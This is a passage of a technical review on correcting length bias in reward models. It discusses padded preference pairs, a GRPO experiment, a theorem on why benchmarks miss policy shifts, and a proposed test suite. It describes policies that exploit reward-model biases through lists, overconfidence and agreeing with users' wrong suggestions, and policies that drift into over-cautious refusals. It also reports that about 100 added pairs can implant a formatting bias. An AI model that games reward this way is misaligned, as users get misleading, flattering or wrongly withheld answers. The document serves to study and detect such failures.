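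It is unclear which model judged the answers, because Kim and colleagues describe Llama-2-7B-chat as both the baseline and the judge. If it was both, it was judging its own answers. They repeated the evaluation with two newer Llama models in its place and found the same pattern, with much lower win rates. With Llama-3.1-8B, the raw win rate was 8.4% for ordinary PPO and 9.3–9.4% for the two policies trained with edited pairs. The length-controlled rate rose from 7.1% to 12.5%.

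The paper also swaps the names of those two policies between its main table and its appendix. The main table attributes the 37.2% to the reward model fine-tuned from an existing reward model, but the appendix attributes it to the one trained from the plain language model. The appendix is probably right, because the lengths in its two later tables match its labels. The policies differ by only about one point, so the mistake hardly affects the conclusion.

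The comparison with ODIN is harder to defend. The paper gives the maximum answer length in ODIN's PPO training as 128 tokens in the text but 1,024 in the accompanying table, and the two learning rates also differ by a factor of ten. A cap of 128 tokens could by itself have taught the policy to write short answers. Kim and colleagues also used a different software library for ODIN's PPO run than for their own. ODIN's win rate of 11.3%, less than half the starting model's, may reflect a faulty training run rather than a weakness in the method.

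The experiment also cannot show that padding alone shortened the answers, because about half of the training pairs were length-fixed edits and some of the rest contained a compressed answer instead of a padded one. A reward that ignored length would give the policy no direct incentive to halve its answers. The new reward models either penalised length or favoured answers that left out material not worth reading, which made up much of the starting model's output. Training one reward model on the relabelled pairs and another on the length-fixed edits, then running PPO with each, would help to separate the two explanations.

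## Overcorrection and the shift to other biases

A correction for length bias can shorten answers and still fail in two ways. It may overcorrect, so that the reward model or the policy favours answers that leave out something useful. Or the policy may stop lengthening its answers but shift to another feature that raises its reward, such as confident wording, lists or agreement with the user. *Reward Bias Substitution* is named after this shift and explains why the usual tests of reward models can miss both failures.

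### Answers that become too short

*Reward Bias Substitution* reports the results of PPO runs by Bu and colleagues, which started from a model that averaged 198 tokens per answer. With an ordinary reward model, the average rose to 261 tokens. With a reward model trained on length-balanced data, it fell to 125, so the correction removed 216% of the length inflation. GPT-4o preferred these shorter answers in 25% of comparisons and the opponent's answers in 45%. The adaptive method, which adjusts the weight given to length for each question, averaged 228 tokens, keeping about half of the added length. It won 37% of comparisons and lost 28%. GPT-4o's preference for detailed answers may explain part of the difference.

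Reward models can overcorrect before any policy trains on them. The newer reward models in *One Bias After Another* often scored a concise wrong solution above a wordy correct one, and Bharadwaj and colleagues saw signs of overcorrection when they trained against structure and sycophancy. The main method in *Patterning in Practice* gave less weight to training pairs in which a long, helpful answer beat a short refusal. *Reward Bias Substitution* reports that the retrained reward model's accuracy fell by 44 points on the easy version of a test with harmless requests because the model had come to favour refusals.

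### Other features that earn reward

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, measured how reward models respond to formatting. They took 200 answers containing lists and removed only the list formatting. A reward model called FsfairX preferred the version with the list in 68.5% of pairs. After another team fine-tuned FsfairX on data meant to remove several other biases, it preferred the list in 84% of pairs, though its preference for bold text fell from 95.5% to 77.5%.

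Training can also exploit a reward model's bias towards agreeing with the user. *One Bias After Another* took questions that a reward model could answer correctly, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The five reward models preferred the user's wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases. Favouring shorter answers may encourage this agreement. *Reward Bias Substitution* analysed 14,375 answers from eight chatbots to people whom Reddit users had judged at fault in a dispute. Answers that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter, after adjustment for the chatbot and the prompt. This is only a correlation, and the chatbots' separate yes-or-no verdicts showed no reliable link with length.

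### The GRPO experiment

In the paper's main experiment, the team trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, with GRPO for 600 steps. The reward was the score from Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B minus a penalty of $\lambda$ points per 100 tokens. The team tested $\lambda$ values of 0, 4 and 8, with four random seeds for each.

They then tested the policies on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and on TriviaQA, whose factual questions need a written answer. For each TriviaQA question, each policy also had to give the probability that its answer was right.

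| Measure | Starting model | $\lambda = 0$ | $\lambda = 4$ | $\lambda = 8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer length, tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Confidence ranks a right answer above a wrong one | 71% | 72% | 71% | 65% |
| Right answers abandoned when the user objects | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |

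With the penalty at $\lambda = 8$, answers were shorter and more confident, and many more of them were wrong. Stated confidence also became a poorer guide to which answers were right. The policy did not become significantly more likely to give in when the user objected. Without a penalty, accuracy and confidence stayed at the starting model's level, so reinforcement learning alone did not cause the drop in accuracy.

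*Reward Bias Substitution* attributes the rise in confidence to a loss of hedging. Language models often qualify and elaborate when they are unsure, and reward models tend to give hedged answers lower scores. A length penalty lowers the score further for the words each hedge adds, so the policy has two reasons to drop it. The paper did not check whether the reward model's scores for these policies' answers depended on how confident the answers sounded.

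Dropping hedges can't easily explain the whole result, because it raises stated confidence without making right answers wrong. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew from 24 points to 43, but 15 of those 19 extra points came from lower accuracy and only four from higher confidence. The strong penalty may also have damaged the policy's free-form writing, which MMLU would hardly detect because its answers are single letters. The team did not measure whether the policy refused more questions. The paper classes the result as substitution because another unwanted feature rose while quality fell, but the experiment doesn't show that the rise in confidence caused the fall in accuracy.

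The harm also depends on the strength of the penalty. At $\lambda = 4$, answers were already slightly shorter than the starting model's, but the changes in confidence and accuracy were small enough to be chance. Clear harm appeared at $\lambda = 8$, where answers were 11% shorter than the starting model's, though the 95% interval for TriviaQA accuracy is wide, from 29% to 52%. Most of that range reflects differences between the four runs, since a sample of 1,000 questions would alone give an uncertainty of only about three points either way.

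This evidence comes from one policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites related evidence from a different setup, in which Miao and colleagues applied the PPO length penalty of Singhal and colleagues to three other language models. Win rates still declined late in training, and the policies began to give over-cautious refusals. Miao and colleagues gave examples of these refusals but did not compare their frequency with that of an unpenalised policy.

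### Two published corrections on five reward models

The team also tested whether existing length corrections still work when a reward model selects answers. They used the post-hoc calibration of Huang and colleagues, which subtracts a fitted curve from the scores, and the correction from *One Bias After Another*, which removes a length direction from the network's internal state. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct generated 64 answers to each prompt, and five reward models each selected the highest-scoring answer before and after correction.

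When the team pooled the answers to all the AlpacaEval prompts, calibration reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-64 selection only compares answers to the same prompt, and the results within prompts were different. The table gives the average correlation within each prompt's answers and the length-controlled win rate of the corrected selections against the uncorrected ones.

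| Reward model | Correlation before | After calibration | Win rate | After direction removed | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.048 | 50.4% | 0.005 | 54.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | 48.7% | −0.011 | 46.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 50.1% | 0.087 | 51.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 48.2% | 0.032 | 51.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 51.2% | 0.041 | 51.8% |

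After calibration, all four newer reward models favoured shorter answers to the same prompt. This is probably because some prompts call for long answers and also attract high rewards. The fitted curve treats that difference between prompts as length bias, so subtracting the curve penalises the longer of two answers to the same prompt. On the mathematics problems of GSM8K, all five calibrated reward models instead favoured longer solutions. Harder problems may need longer solutions that earn lower rewards, which would make the curve slope downwards. AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy in selecting solutions fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

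Most effects on quality were small, and the correlation didn't predict them well. Skywork-Qwen-0.6B ended with the strongest preference for short answers but a slightly better win rate. Removing the length direction from AllenAI-Llama-8B brought its correlation close to zero but gave the worst win rate in the table. The team used one untuned setting for calibration, and some of its members had developed the competing method. They didn't track other features of the selected answers, so the losses could reflect either overcorrection or a shift to other biases.

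### Why a fixed set of answers can't settle the matter

Reward-model benchmarks score a fixed set of answers, but a trained policy writes new ones. *Reward Bias Substitution* proves that this gap can hide the outcome completely. The proof needs only three features, which can stand for length, confidence and quality. People care about quality alone, while the reward model adds up all three:

$$R = \text{length} + \text{confidence} + \text{quality}.$$

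A perfect correction deletes the length term and leaves the rest untouched. Suppose developers now train four policies, each from a different starting model. The starting models differ only in how length goes together with confidence and quality in their answers. If a model's longer answers tend to be less confident, the reward for length was holding confidence down, and deleting it lets confidence rise. If its longer answers tend to be better, deleting that reward lowers quality. With every feature scaled to a variance of 1, the average of feature $j$ changes by

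$$\Delta_j = -\frac{\rho_j}{\beta},$$

where $\rho_j$ is the correlation between length and that feature in the starting model's answers, and $\beta$ is the strength of the KL penalty. With $\beta = 1$, the four cases are:

| Outcome | Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |
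| Success with a side effect | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Substitution | −0.5 | 0.2 | +0.5 | −0.2 |
| Overcorrection | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

(In the paper's own example, longer answers are more confident, so confidence falls where the table shows a rise. The paper counts a change in either direction as substitution.)

The reward model, the correction and the test answers are identical in all four cases, so any score computed from them must be the same, even if the benchmark's designers know the true quality of every test answer. Adding test answers doesn't help, because the missing information is about the policy.

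The proof assumes that training reaches the best policy under the KL penalty, that rewards are bounded, and that no feature merely duplicates the others. Its example uses a linear reward and bell-shaped distributions to keep the algebra simple. The result shows that such cases exist, but not how common they are. Benchmark scores can still be useful in practice. In an experiment by Wen and colleagues that the paper cites, across ten reward models, accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with performance in best-of-N selection and 0.61 with performance in PPO.

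Researchers can also get around the theorem when the test answers come from the starting model. If they know $\beta$, they can weight each answer in proportion to $e^{R/\beta}$ to estimate what the trained policy would write. This estimate becomes unreliable when training favours answers that the starting model rarely produces, which is when surprises are most likely.

A companion theorem states what evidence is enough to show that the correction succeeded. Researchers compare answers from policies trained with and without the correction, measuring true quality and every unwanted feature other than length. The correction succeeded if quality rises and none of those features changes. This follows almost directly from how the paper defines the outcomes, but it is hard to apply because nobody has a complete list of unwanted features or a perfect measure of quality. A real test can show at most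 that no substitution occurred among the features it measured.

None of the 30 published methods in the paper's survey meets this standard. Five lowered quality in at least one setting, two of them only in the team's own tests of the corrections above. Another twelve improved the policy, but too few other features were measured to rule out a side effect. For the remaining thirteen, the published results don't isolate the method's effect on a policy's quality. None of the 30 came with a measurement of the trained policy's confidence. The standard is demanding, and a method that doesn't meet it may still work.

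### How far this reaches padded pairs

The survey includes Kim and colleagues' padded pairs among the twelve. Their policies improved, but nobody measured whether the shorter answers had also become more confident or more agreeable.

The GRPO result does not apply directly to padded pairs. A length penalty lowers the reward for every token, including those in a useful hedge. A faithful padded pair keeps the claims and the stated confidence fixed, so it does not train the reward model to score useful hedges lower. It also compares two versions of an answer to the same prompt, which avoids the error caused by pooling prompts in calibration.

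Content-fixed edits also change length directly, whereas *Reward Bias Substitution* describes existing length corrections as associational, meaning that they rely on correlations with length.

But the theorem still applies, because ideal padded pairs would remove only the length term from the reward model, as the correction in the proof does. All four outcomes would remain possible, depending on the starting model. Padding can give a better estimate of the length bonus, but that isn't enough to predict what the policy will do once the bonus is gone.

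The policy may also produce kinds of padding that the edited training pairs didn't cover, such as a table that repeats the text above it. These gaps matter in reinforcement learning because the policy keeps generating new answers and learns to repeat whatever scores well.

### A consistent mark in synthetic pairs

Rewritten answers can also introduce a new bias. Zhang and colleagues tested how few pairs this takes. They deleted the pairs that contained the format under study from a set of 71,600 preference pairs, then added a small number of pairs whose answers differed only in bold text or in list formatting. The formatted answer was always the chosen one.

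| Added pairs, as a share of the data | Bold version preferred | List version preferred |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The added set made up 0.14% of the data, or at most about 100 pairs. So few pairs were enough to teach the model the pattern because nothing else in them could explain the label, and the rest of the data contained no counterexamples.

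Policy training then amplified the preference. When the team trained a policy with a reward model biased towards both formats, PPO and repeated rounds of DPO on the policy's newest answers both increased lists and bold text more than a single round of DPO did. Even the reward model trained without the added pairs led to more of both formats when the team used it to train Llama-3-8B-it, which already used them often. Deleting every formatted pair from the data therefore did not prevent the increase.

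Padded pairs have the same structure as the added pairs in this experiment. If every rejected answer shares a stock opening or one rewriter's habits, the reward model can learn to penalise that feature instead of length. The side effects depend on the feature. For example, if all the padded answers are in flowing prose and many of the chosen ones contain lists, training could make the model favour lists.

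Tie labels reduce this risk because a tie pushes the weights on both length and the mark towards zero. With strict labels, developers can use several rewriters, pass the unpadded answer through a rewriter too, and count lists, bold text, hedges and stock openings in both answers. As a further check, they can train a small classifier to identify the padded answer without using length. If it can do so from formatting or stock phrases alone, the reward model can too.

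### A practical test

A useful test has to measure how the reward model responds to unfamiliar padding, how it handles questions that need long answers, and how a policy behaves after being optimised against it.

To test the reward model on unfamiliar padding, developers should leave whole types of padding out of training. If the training pairs use filler and redundant phrases from one model, the test can use repeated summaries, unnecessary headings and restated questions from another model or from people. The test should also include padding from the trained policy. Editors can take a sample of the policy's answers and cut everything that adds nothing, and the reward model can then score both versions. If the full versions consistently score higher, the policy is getting reward from padding that the training pairs missed.

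Testing the reward model on questions that need long answers guards against overcorrection. Each question should come with a complete long answer and a shorter one that leaves out something the user needs, such as a step in a tutorial or an exception to a legal rule. The model should prefer the complete answer about as often as it did before the correction. A matching set of questions that need only one-line answers shows whether the model still prefers a short answer when one is enough.

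The last part compares two policies trained from the same starting model with the same KL penalty, one using the ordinary reward model and the other using the corrected version. Developers should also report the spread of the rewards before and after correction, to show whether the scale has changed. Best-of-64 selection is a first check that takes less compute, but it can't reveal padding that the starting model never writes. The theorem is a reason to repeat the comparison with a starting model from another family.

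| Feature of the policy's answers | Measurement | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | Factual accuracy, and human or independent ratings | Falls relative to the ordinary policy |
| Completeness | Required points covered on questions that need long answers | Falls as answers shorten |
| Confidence | Stated probability compared with accuracy | The gap widens |
| Agreement | Right answers abandoned after the user objects | Becomes more common |
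| Formatting | Share of answers with lists or bold text | Rises without a request for it |
| Refusals | Share of harmless requests refused | Rises |

The spread of TriviaQA results in the GRPO experiment suggests that several training runs per reward model matter more than thousands of extra questions. Testing ten independent features at a 5% threshold each gives a 40% chance of at least one false alarm, so new runs are needed to check a warning sign before anyone acts on it.

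If quality falls, developers can repeat the training with a quarter, half and three quarters of the padded pairs. If quality improves at one of these levels, the full set was too strong a correction. If no amount helps, the reward for length was probably a proxy for useful detail, and the reward model needs pairs that teach it to recognise that detail directly.

If another feature rises when length is corrected, developers can correct both together. Zhang and colleagues corrected for bold text and lists at once with an extended version of ODIN's separate rewards. The reward model's preference for bold text fell from 89% to 50.5% and its preference for lists from 92.5% to 53%, with little or no loss of accuracy on RewardBench. They did not train a policy with that reward model, so it is unknown whether the policy would have produced more of a third feature.
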